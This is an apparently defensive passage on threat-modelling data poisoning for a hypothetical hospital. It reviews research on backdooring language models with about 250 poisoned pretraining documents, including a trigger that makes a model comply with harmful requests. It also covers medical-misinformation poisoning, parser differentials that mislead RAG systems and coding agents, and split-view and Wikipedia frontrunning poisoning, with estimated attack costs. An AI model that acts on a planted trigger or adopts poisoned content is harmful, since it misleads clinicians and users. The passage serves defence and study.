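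Gu and colleagues found signs of such an added rule inside their models. In the handwritten-digit model, some filters in the first layer appeared to recognise only the trigger. In the traffic-sign model, three groups of neurons near the end of the network activated only when the sticker was present.

An accuracy test then misses the backdoor because the test data contains hardly any triggers. Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on 10,000 past prescriptions and only one has the rare spelling. A backdoor that works every time can change only that one result, or 0.01% of the total. In the digit experiments with a single target, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

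Barreno and colleagues had suggested a test set of known intrusions and variants of them. The hospital could similarly keep a list of dangerous doses and check every morning that the classifier flags them all before anyone relies on it. This would catch targeted poisoning of any dose on the list but miss the backdoor, because the list would use normal spellings and nobody at the hospital would know which spelling to add. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists triggers as varied as faint patterns in images, single words, whole sentences and a style of writing, so guessing the trigger is not a practical defence.

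### Microsoft's questions about training data

Security engineers rarely read machine learning research, and data scientists rarely do threat modelling. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote Microsoft's guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, so that the two groups could discuss these attacks. It supplements the threat modelling that Microsoft already required. It gives each new threat a "traditional parallel" from ordinary software security, though it does not mention STRIDE by name. Targeted poisoning is rated critical, and its parallel is an attacker who has installed hidden software on a machine and stays there. Indiscriminate poisoning is rated one level lower, "important", and its parallel is denial of service by a user with a valid login.

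The main addition concerns trust boundaries. Marshall and colleagues tell teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. They call data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect it and many teams trained on unchecked public data. In their example, a company trains a model on oil futures data from a well-known, trusted website without noticing that an intruder has broken into the site and changed the figures. A hospital that followed the guidance would therefore have an entry for false doses on a manufacturer's genuine website, which the STRIDE chart lacks.

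Most of the guidance consists of questions for a security review, some of which deal with how poisoned data could get in. A team has to say who can contribute to its data, whether it trains on material from users, and how it protects its connection to online sources. It also has to ask whether those sources have any way to report a break-in to their customers. The hospital probably doesn't know whether most manufacturers do. The team also has to take the attacker's side and consider how it would attack its own sources if it wanted to harm a competitor.

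Other questions deal with detection and recovery. How would the team know that someone had poisoned its data, or that its outputs were wrong when no error appeared? If it found a false record, could it find out when the record entered the data set, quarantine it, and retrain the model or return to an earlier version? The hospital's records have a source and a date, which would help to trace a forged bulletin, but they do not show which employee edited a staff page. To return to an earlier classifier, the hospital would also have to keep a dated copy of each night's model and the records used to train it.

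The proposed countermeasures work best against general degradation. Marshall and colleagues recommend checking the data daily for unusual shifts, removing outliers, and using reject-on-negative-impact, which discards training examples that make the model worse. Backdoor examples may be too few to show up in the daily checks, and because they don't reduce ordinary accuracy, reject-on-negative-impact would not single them out.

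In the guidance, a backdoor comes from a malicious company that trains the model, as in *BadNets*, and the main advice is to train sensitive models in-house. The hospital trains its classifier in-house, but that does not protect it from a backdoor that arrives in a bulletin.

### How much poison a language model needs

Language models made it more important to know how much data an attacker must poison. These models start with pretraining, a long stage in which they learn from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of this text could plant several kinds of backdoor. A model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) may learn from 260 billion tokens, the pieces of words in which models process text, so the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens. If the required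 share stayed the same, every increase in training data would make the attack harder.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each data set and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

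The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size and with every amount of clean data tested. The table compares those 250 documents with the number an attacker would need under the older assumption of 0.1%, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

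| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times the smallest amount of clean text in the study, which should dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The poison probably also stays effective because the clean text doesn't teach the model a different response to the trigger.

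They found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones were required.

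The number of poisoned examples mattered most, but how they were spread across training steps also had some effect. When the researchers packed many into the same step, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that poisoned examples have to appear in a certain number of separate steps, and they expect a real attacker's documents to be spread thinly enough for this not to matter.

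### What the 250 documents leave open

The study did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning and safety training that precede a model's release, and it states that it does not demonstrate a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in the language-switching models, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Earlier evidence is inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors persisted through later training, but they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had been trained on less text than is usual for their size.

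Later papers sometimes overlook this gap. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits both teams with showing that the implanted behaviour survives later training, but Souly and colleagues expressly do not claim this. The paper examines a harder question, whether poisoned pretraining text can make an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) take a harmful action after all its later training. It notes that the earlier studies looked only at what chatbots write.

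Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to implant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model they tested was much smaller than the leading models. It concludes that the result makes poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. That seems fair. The experiments with German and with harmful requests suggest that the constant document count is not specific to gibberish, but the researchers ran them on existing models and did not repeat the full range of sizes.

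*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies the same two behaviours, gibberish and language switching, in models of four sizes. It does not resolve the question because it sets the amount of poison as a rate rather than a fixed count. Its scaling plots use only clean text, so they show how poison affects ordinary performance, not how reliably a trigger works.

### False medicine without a trigger

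The hospital has more reason to fear a plausible wrong answer than gibberish. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied this danger in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where they work, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding medical misinformation written by an AI model. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in one experiment they used 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, which led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content.

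There was no trigger, so anyone who asked an ordinary question about the subject might get a harmful answer. TechSpot quotes the researchers as saying that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. Attempts to repair the models afterwards failed, including instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. This is evidence that false claims can survive at least some later training, though it doesn't show that a backdoor would.

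The study is not a second confirmation of the constant count. False articles about vaccines compete with accurate ones, so the amount of genuine text on a subject may well matter more here than it does for a trigger. To test this, researchers would have to hold the number of false articles constant while increasing the amount of genuine text. The physician Carew, who reviewed the study for other doctors, considers its reliance on a single training data set a significant limitation.

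Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their software picks out medical terms in an answer and compares the claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, so about 8% would still get through. The 91.9% figure does not measure how often the software rejects correct answers.

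The check also depends on the graph. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigate whether someone could use AI-written text to corrupt graphs built from the medical literature. The hospital should therefore not build its graph from the same bulletins that feed its assistant, since one forged bulletin could then put the same false dose into both the answer and the check.

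### The poisoning step in an attack tree

Suppose the analysts draw an attack tree for planting a backdoor in a language model through its pretraining data. Four steps belong under an AND node because the attacker must complete all of them: write the poisoned documents, get them into the developer's collection, get them past the filters, and have the backdoor survive later training.

The first step costs very different amounts under the old and new assumptions. Let c be the cost of one document, T the number of tokens in the training data, s the share that must be poisoned and L the length of a document in tokens. Under the old assumption, the documents cost c × s × T / L, which doubles whenever the training data doubles. If a fixed number N is enough, they cost c × N regardless of the data set's size. At a hypothetical $2 per document, the documents needed to attack the largest model in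 the table would cost about $310,000 under the old assumption and $500 under the new one. Souly and colleagues argue that growth in training data now favours the attacker, because a larger collection offers more places to insert documents while the number required hardly changes.

Filtering raises the cost again. If only a fraction r of the published documents reaches the training set, the attacker has to publish N / r documents. A filter that removes nine out of ten would raise the number from 250 to 2,500 and the cost to $5,000. But poisoned documents tend to resemble one another, so a filter that recognises one may remove them all, in which case publishing more would not help. It is therefore better to enter the filter's success in the threat model as a probability than as a cost. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites work from 2026 which found that poisoned content can get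 into realistic web-crawl pipelines, and other work in which the trigger did not have to appear explicitly in the training text. A filter that searches for a suspicious phrase would not find the trigger in the second case.

The analysts also have to estimate the probability that the backdoor survives later training, for which no reliable figure exists. If they guess that the documents get past the filters with probability 0.5 and that the backdoor then survives with probability 0.2, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, assuming that the attacker manages the other steps. Nobody knows whether a backdoor planted with 1,000 documents would survive better than one planted with 250, so the analysts cannot assume that a richer attacker could buy a higher chance of success.

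An attacker might avoid most of that uncertainty by poisoning the fine-tuning data instead, an alternative that belongs under an OR in the tree. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested poisoned fine-tuning on tasks in disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and found both open and proprietary models vulnerable. Access is harder to get, because a stranger who can publish web pages normally can't write to a developer's fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors who supply such data as a possible route, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

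If the hospital's alarm sounds only when more than 1% of its training records change overnight, it will miss 250 altered records in 100,000 (0.25%). The 250-document result comes from language models and doesn't establish a safe number for a small prescription classifier, but it is a good reason to set alarms by count and to review changed records from each source separately. The hospital can also inspect the classifier after training and test it on a small set of records that pharmacists have verified by hand.

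The hospital has fewer options with the language model it acquired. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* groups defences by whether developers apply them before, during or after training. Defences applied before training remove suspicious examples from the training data, which the hospital has never seen. The others require access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents the model over the internet also lacks. It would have to rely on its supplier for these defences and add its own controls on the model's answers.

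## Schema mismatches, from data fault to security threat, 2015 to 2026

A schema mismatch can cause a wrong dose to reach the hospital's clinicians even if nobody has forged a bulletin. A schema is the agreed fields, types, units and limits of the data passed between two steps of a pipeline. A mismatch occurs when the data one step sends differs from what the next is built to receive. Engineers first studied such mismatches as a cause of unreliable models. Security researchers have since found that an outsider can cause one deliberately with a document that looks normal.

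### Fifty micrograms and fifty milligrams

Suppose the manufacturer of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, lists a dose of 50 micrograms, then redesigns its page and moves the unit from the dose column to the table's heading. The hospital's parser now finds a dose of 50 with no unit, so it fills in "milligram", a default that a programmer chose years ago because most drugs in the index come in milligrams. The recorded dose is 1,000 times too high, but it still passes validation because 50 is a number and milligram is on the approved list.

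Two faults combine here, a field that moved and a default that nobody sees. The table lists the common kinds of mismatch.

| Kind of mismatch | Example at the hospital | Why it can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or renamed field | A manufacturer renames "dose" as "strength", and the parser leaves the dose empty | The later steps accept empty fields |
| Changed unit | A manufacturer switches from micrograms to milligrams, and the parser keeps writing "microgram" | The number and the unit are both valid |
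| Changed type | The dose "50" becomes the text "50–100", and the parser keeps only the first number | The record still contains a number |
| Silent default | The parser turns a missing unit into "milligram" | The record looks complete |
| Duplicate column | A table gains a second column headed "dose", for the maximum, and the parser keeps the last one it finds | Both columns hold plausible doses |
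| Difference between training and service | The nightly training converts doses to micrograms, but the prescription software sends the classifier milligrams | Each side is consistent with itself |

Engineers call the last kind training/serving skew. In the example, the classifier learned that 50 is the usual value, so it raises a false alarm when a correct prescription for 0.05 milligrams arrives as 0.05. A prescription for 50 milligrams, a thousandfold overdose, arrives as 50 and looks normal. Every record in the index is correct, and inspecting the training data would not reveal the problem.

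### Technical debt and data validation

Software engineers use the term technical debt for the extra work that building something quickly creates later. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) at Google argued that machine learning systems accumulate this debt especially easily, partly because data dependencies are harder to trace than code dependencies. Compilers can identify which pieces of code rely on each other, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were far less common.

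"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) gives the example of a company that introduces new product numbers and keeps the old ones during the transition. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the model loses an input that everyone had thought obsolete.

If a data source has always been slightly off, the model has probably adapted to the error, and fixing the source without notice then makes the model's results worse. The hospital could have this problem if a manufacturer mislabels micrograms as milligrams and the pipeline team adds a rule that divides that manufacturer's doses by 1,000. If the rule is still running when the manufacturer corrects its labels, it will make the doses too low by a factor of 1,000.

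Sculley and colleagues also warn against plain data types, such as a number with no record of what it stands for. A dose stored as "50" can lose its unit at any step, whereas "50 micrograms", stored in a form that software cannot split, would at least cause a visible error. They recommend versioned copies too, where a team freezes a copy of its input and moves to a newer one only after checking it. They concede that the copy may go stale, which is itself dangerous for drug information.

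The problem extends beyond Google. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues at Amazon write in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* that subtle changes in input data can make a model behave unpredictably, and they call for validation systems that scale.

In 2019, Breck and colleagues described Google's data validation system in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of production data a day, though these figures don't measure what share of faults it caught. Breck and colleagues stress that machine learning pipelines "soldier on" when the data takes an unexpected form. If a field is missing, for example, a model usually returns an answer anyway, whereas an ordinary program often crashes.

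A validator of this type normally begins by inferring a schema from data that engineers believe to be sound. From a month of hospital records, it might infer that every record has a dose, that the dose is a number between 0.1 and 2,000, and that the unit is microgram, milligram or gram. An engineer then has to review the draft schema, because any error already in the data would otherwise become part of the rules.

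The validator next checks each new batch against the schema and reports missing fields, wrong types and values outside the limits. It would report the renamed dose field on the first night but miss the levothyroxine record, because the parser had supplied the default before the check ran. The hospital should therefore validate the data before the parser fills in defaults, or have the parser mark each default it fills in.

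Finally, the validator compares distributions, either between today's batch and earlier ones or between the training data and the data in service. One simple measure is the largest change in the share of any single value v:

d = max |p(v) − q(v)|

Here p(v) is the value's share in the old data and q(v) its share in the new. Suppose micrograms normally make up 12% of the units, milligrams 80% and grams 8%. After a faulty parser update, the shares are 2%, 90% and 8%. The largest change, d, is 0.10, which would trigger an alarm set at 0.05. If only one record in 10,000 has the wrong unit, d is 0.0001 and the alarm does not trigger.

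To catch a single wrong dose, the hospital needs rules for individual drugs, such as a maximum levothyroxine dose of a few hundred micrograms. Pharmacists would have to write and maintain these rules, so it makes sense to start with the drugs where errors would be most dangerous.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other organisations, uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Its customers use the scores to decide which bots to admit. The model depends on a feature file, a list of the request traits it uses to calculate the score. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), a duplicate-column fault in this file caused the company's worst outage since 2019.

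A database query generated the file every five minutes. It looked up a table's columns by table name, without specifying a database. This had worked because only one database's column lists were visible to the account that ran the query. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions to make access control more precise, which also made the underlying tables, with the same columns, visible to the account. The query began to return duplicates, and each duplicate became another feature in the file.

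The software that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the bad file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare describes the file as doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled. The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, had no way to handle this error, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, also places the failures at the point when the bot-management feature tried to evaluate a request.

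The fault spread quickly because Cloudflare publishes a new file to its whole network every few minutes to keep up with bots' changing tactics. Engineers were still rolling out the permission change, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. This pattern, together with an unrelated failure of the company's status page, led the team to suspect an attack. Engineers did not stop producing new files until 14:24. By 14:30 they had distributed an older, sound file and most traffic was flowing. All systems were working normally at 17:06.

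Cloudflare states that no cyber attack or malicious activity caused the outage, directly or indirectly. A threat model should still have an entry for it. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat includes harm without malice, which is enough to justify the entry, but there are also practical reasons.

The fault interfered with security controls. Customers on the older proxy saw no error pages, but every request received a bot score of zero, so those who blocked bots turned away many human visitors. Cloudflare's email protection temporarily lost a source of sender reputation data and detected spam less accurately. Someone who wanted to weaken these controls could have sought the same result with only the ability to change a permission or add columns to a table, neither of which looks much like an attack on a bot detector.

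The entry would also record the unwritten assumption that a file from the company's own database is safe to load. Cloudflare now plans to treat files it generates as cautiously as user input. In a data-flow diagram, this amounts to drawing a trust boundary in front of the file. The hospital could draw one between its parser and the embedding step.

### One file, two readings

A mismatch can also arise between a program and a person. Suppose a manufacturer publishes its doses in a spreadsheet with a column headed "mg". The cell for levothyroxine stores the number 50, with a display format that divides it by 1,000. A pharmacist who opens the file sees the correct dose, 0.05 mg, and approves it. The hospital's software reads the stored number and enters 50 mg in the index. Security researchers call such a disagreement between two readers of the same format a parser differential. An attacker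 who creates one deliberately can get a document past a human reviewer.

Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, studied this weakness in RAG document loaders, the programs that turn files into text for a search index. They distinguished content obfuscation, which keeps a loader from reading genuine text correctly, from content injection, which adds text that a human reader does not notice. They tested 19 techniques on five popular loaders, using Word, HTML and PDF files, and the attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. They also reported high success rates on six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants.

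They started from a list of techniques, so their result doesn't show how many other differences exist. In *Beyond the Editing Canvas*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead searched the specification of Microsoft's Office formats. A language model picked out 639 passages that might allow two readings. The researchers turned as many as they could into test files, then compared what Office displayed with what 13 extraction tools returned. After removing duplicates and cases outside their scope, they had 21 distinct mechanisms for producing a mismatch. In one, a cell stores both a formula and an earlier result. Excel recalculates and shows 57,299, while a tool that cannot calculate returns the stored 92,874.

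All 13 tools returned the unseen value for at least one mechanism. Liu and colleagues then built 210 realistic documents and submitted them to four commercial interfaces that developers use to send files to language models. Depending on the interface, the models gave the unseen value in 48% to 76% of trials.

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, examined ten extraction tools and found 31 places in Office files where at least one tool departed from what a reader sees. In 19, a tool picked up text the reader cannot see, and in 12 it dropped visible text. The omissions are easy to underestimate. One test document, a pump manual, gives the maximum safe pressure in the footer. A tool that extracts only the main text loses the limit, so the model's summary lacks the warning even though each sentence in it may be accurate.

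Li tried five attacks on four chat assistants and four coding agents, testing each attack ten times per product. An attack counted as successful if the product adopted the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy, which happened in 64% of the 400 trials. The most effective attack, the number format that hides a factor of 1,000, misled seven of the eight products in at least nine of ten trials. Li used few documents for each attack, so the 64% does not predict how often a product would misread files in general.

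How a product read a file mattered more than which model it used. Google's Gemini assistant was misled in every trial, and its coding agent Antigravity in 22%. Anthropic's Claude assistant was misled in 80% of trials, and Claude Code in 24%. Antigravity and Claude Code unpacked the files and inspected their parts, whereas other agents accepted the output of a standard extraction tool. Liu and colleagues also found that exposure varied between interfaces whose provider said they used the same model.

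In a separate experiment, Li gave three current models only the extracted text. All three repeated the false reading in every trial but answered correctly when the text matched what a reader would see. One of them checked the inflated total against the individual items and found that they matched, because the extraction had inflated the items too. Asking the hospital's language model to double-check its figures would therefore not have helped.

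The same weakness exists outside Office files. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites work on web comments that are hidden on the displayed page but stay in the text a model receives, and on fonts that display a different character from the one stored in the file. In many of these cases, the hidden text is an instruction to the model. Li's documents contain no instructions, so a filter that searches for instructions would miss them.

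### Defences against a second reading

Some defences clean incoming text. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on RAG systems, includes a sanitiser that removes hidden or off-screen elements, and a normalisation step that strips invisible characters and replaces unusual ones with standard forms. It can also restrict answers to passages that the model quotes and cites. Sanitising should work well against hidden text, but it does not fix problems with a number format or a dropped footer, where no text is hidden. Citations would not help with the levothyroxine spreadsheet either, because the indexed passage contains the 50 mg figure.

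Comparing the outputs of two extraction tools would protect the hospital less than it might expect, because the tools tend to make the same mistakes. When Li stored 1,000,000 in a cell that Excel displays as $1,000, six of seven spreadsheet tools returned 1,000,000, so comparing any two of those six would not have revealed the error.

A better comparison is with what the human reader sees. Li's defence, Prism, follows the file format's display rules to work out which text is visible and how each number appears. This takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the rules don't determine the layout, as with text boxes on a slide, Prism renders the document in two programs and has a vision model read the results, which takes about 12 seconds. At that speed, the hospital would need an hour a night to process 300 bulletins, and a pipeline with a million such files would need about 139 days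 on one machine.

On 28 additional attack documents, the three models were misled in all 84 answers when they read text from ordinary extraction, and in none when they read Prism's version. When Li used Prism only to check another tool's output, it flagged five of 193 harmless files, and several of those five did contain text that a reader would not see. These are good results, but Li designed both the attacks and the defence, and someone who knows how Prism works would look for gaps. Li found a possible gap when text too small to read got past the fast check. Li has not yet tested the slower check, which reads an image of the page, on such text.

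### Quality or security

A data engineer might argue that schema mismatches are a matter for quality control. Most are honest mistakes, and they are common. In a sample of 2,229 public Office files, Li found number formats that materially change the displayed value in 7% of spreadsheets, and hidden text in 7% of Word documents. If the hospital's security analysts recorded every such fault, their threat model would become a list of software bugs that few people would read.

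The objection is right about the numbers, but they only cover normal use. Quality tests estimate how often a fault occurs by accident, so a fault that affects one bulletin in 100,000 will rank low. An attacker who knows about the fault and can edit a bulletin can trigger it every time, for any drug they choose. The fault's rarity also helps the attacker, because the hospital has had little reason to fix it.

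The attacker may not have to cause the mismatch. Someone who notices that the assistant gives wrong doses after a manufacturer's redesign can wait for the next redesign. Manufacturers often announce such changes, and anyone allowed to question the assistant can check the effect. Waiting takes almost no effort and leaves no forged document for investigators to find.

A failed check can also disable other controls. If a missing unit crashes the hospital's classifier, pharmacists lose its warnings about all unusual prescriptions, including ones unrelated to the faulty record. A mismatch can therefore make a different attack easier, so its effect on the dose alone is a poor measure of its importance.

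To address the engineer's worry about length, the hospital could include a mismatch in the threat model only if an outsider can cause it, an outsider can observe and exploit it, or it affects a security control. The quality team can handle a misspelt manufacturer's name that no later step uses.

### Rejecting a record or filling in a default

When a check finds a record with a missing value, the pipeline can fill in a default or reject the record. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new records lack a unit, and that 18 of them should say milligram and two microgram. A default of "milligram" gets 18 right without any work, but the other two doses enter the index wrong by a factor of 1,000. Rejecting all 20 avoids those errors, but a pharmacist then has to review the records, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each, and clinicians cannot look up the new information until the review is done.

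A default unit looks worse when an attacker is involved. The default is right in 90% of cases where the unit is missing by accident, but an attacker would remove the unit only from bulletins about drugs measured in micrograms, where the default is always wrong. Defaults are acceptable for fields in which a wrong value does little harm, such as the language of a bulletin, but doses and units should not have them.

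An attacker can also exploit rejection. Someone who wants to suppress a genuine safety warning could damage its format so that the parser rejects it. If the pipeline rejects a whole batch over one bad record, a single malformed page blocks every other bulletin that night. It is safer to set aside the individual record, alert a pharmacist and let the rest through, and to stop the batch only when an unusual number of records fail.

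Meanwhile, the pipeline can keep using the last good version, which is how Cloudflare ended its outage. A list of bot features that is a few hours old is almost as good as a new one, but an old drug record may give a dose that the manufacturer has just withdrawn. The assistant should therefore display the record's date and warn that a newer bulletin is awaiting review.

The same choice arises when the classifier fails to label a prescription. If the pharmacy's software treats a missing label as "usual", dispensing continues, and anyone who can crash the classifier can switch off the check. The software should send unlabelled prescriptions to a pharmacist. Cloudflare's login service, Access, followed a similar principle during the outage. Most new logins failed, and none of the affected users reached the application behind the login page. A long failure would leave the hospital's pharmacists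 with hundreds of prescriptions to review by hand, and tired reviewers start to approve without reading. The hospital therefore also needs to limit how long it works this way.

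## Interception at the source, 2023 to 2026

The hospital's checks on units and fields begin when a page reaches the parser. If someone has already replaced the page with a forgery in the correct format, the forgery passes every check. This is an example of source interception, which means taking control of data at its origin or on the way to the collector. Most research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get false examples into a training set. In 2023 a team of researchers worked out how someone could do it with well-known data sets, and what it would cost.

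### Origin, address and connection

An attacker can change a manufacturer's bulletin at its source by breaking into the website. On a site that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia, the attacker doesn't need to break in. An attacker can also take over the website's address without breaking in, for example by registering a domain name that the company has stopped paying for. An attacker with access to a network between the manufacturer and the hospital can alter the page in transit.

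Most websites encrypt their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". The server presents a certificate from an outside authority confirming that the certificate's holder controls the domain name, then proves that it is the holder. From then on, the collector detects any change to the data in transit. The hospital therefore knows which server answered and that the page arrived as the server sent it, but not whether the same company controlled the name last year or whether the page still contains the text that a pharmacist once reviewed.

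A domain's new owner can get a certificate as easily as the previous owner could. For *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) bought lapsed domains and obtained valid certificates for them. A collector's connection to one of these domains would have appeared normal.

### A list reviewed once and downloaded later

Split-view poisoning affects data sets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images, but not the images themselves. Maintainers publish such lists because storing and sharing the images would be expensive or raise privacy or copyright problems. Anyone training on the data has to download the images, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list. If a domain has lapsed in the meantime, whoever buys it can control what later downloaders receive from it.

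Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten such data sets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and an expired domain as buyable if a seller of domain names offered it. They ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each data set $1,000 would buy. The table gives five of their results.

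| Data set | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

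An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. Older data sets generally contain more lapsed domains, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the first domains collected had expired by then.

Buying a lapsed domain helps an attacker only if people still download the data set that links to it. To check this, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each data set and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading the data set only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains, including at least one on each, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict measure, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The paper gives the period as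 six months in one place and twelve in another, so the rate of downloads is less certain than the count.

The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which stays in the maintainers' list. To test whether controlling the image is enough, the researchers picked links whose captions already contained a chosen word, such as "apple". In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 of those images (only 0.00025% of the data set) with one unrelated picture and trained a model on the result. The model gave the picture the intended label for six of the ten words they tried.

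The researchers did not poison any data that others could download. Their servers returned "not found" for every image request. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody accepted.

They also searched for earlier attacks by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, whose new owner returned an advertisement for every image request. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the more than four million domains with changed images, so they could easily have missed an attack on a few small domains.

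### An edit just before the snapshot

Some attackers can control a page only briefly. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a false sentence inserted at a random time has little chance of reaching a training set. Developers train on snapshots of all Wikipedia's articles, because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. It publishes the English edition's snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits an article just before the snapshot reaches it, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if editors remove it ten minutes later.

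Wikipedia publishes the starting time of its snapshot, which takes nearly a day and works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. By comparing past snapshots with the public edit history, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when the snapshot would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

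From these two measurements they estimated the share of articles in which a single false edit would get into the snapshot:

share = average over all articles i of (1 − pᵢ) × cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that editors undo the edit before the snapshot reaches article i, and cᵢ is 1 if the attacker makes the edit in time and 0 if not. An early edit gives editors more time to undo it, but a late one may miss the snapshot. With the best timing, the share was 6.5%. This estimate is probably too low, because wherever the snapshot time was uncertain, the researchers assumed the time that was worse for the attacker.

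Corrupting 6.5% of Wikipedia would require editing every article, and the researchers expect bans and edit limits to stop anyone who tried. For an attacker targeting one article, 6.5% is the average chance of success per attempt, and there are 24 snapshots a year. If every attempt had an independent 6.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 1 − 0.935²⁴, or about 80%. Editors would probably protect the article long before the last attempt, but a careful attacker might need only a few attempts.

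Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier to attack because their snapshots are shorter and more predictable. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues considered it unethical to plant false text in Wikipedia in order to time its removal, so they made no edits. Instead they inferred reversals from editors' comments, a less accurate method.

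### Abandoned storage and hijacked addresses

Software also reads from abandoned cloud storage. Many organisations keep files in buckets, named storage spaces on Amazon's S3 service. When the owner deletes a bucket, another customer can register the same name. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look* describes how the security company's researchers registered about 150 abandoned buckets that programs or documentation still pointed to. The work began in November 2024 and cost a little over $400. In two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests, some from government and military networks, banks and universities.

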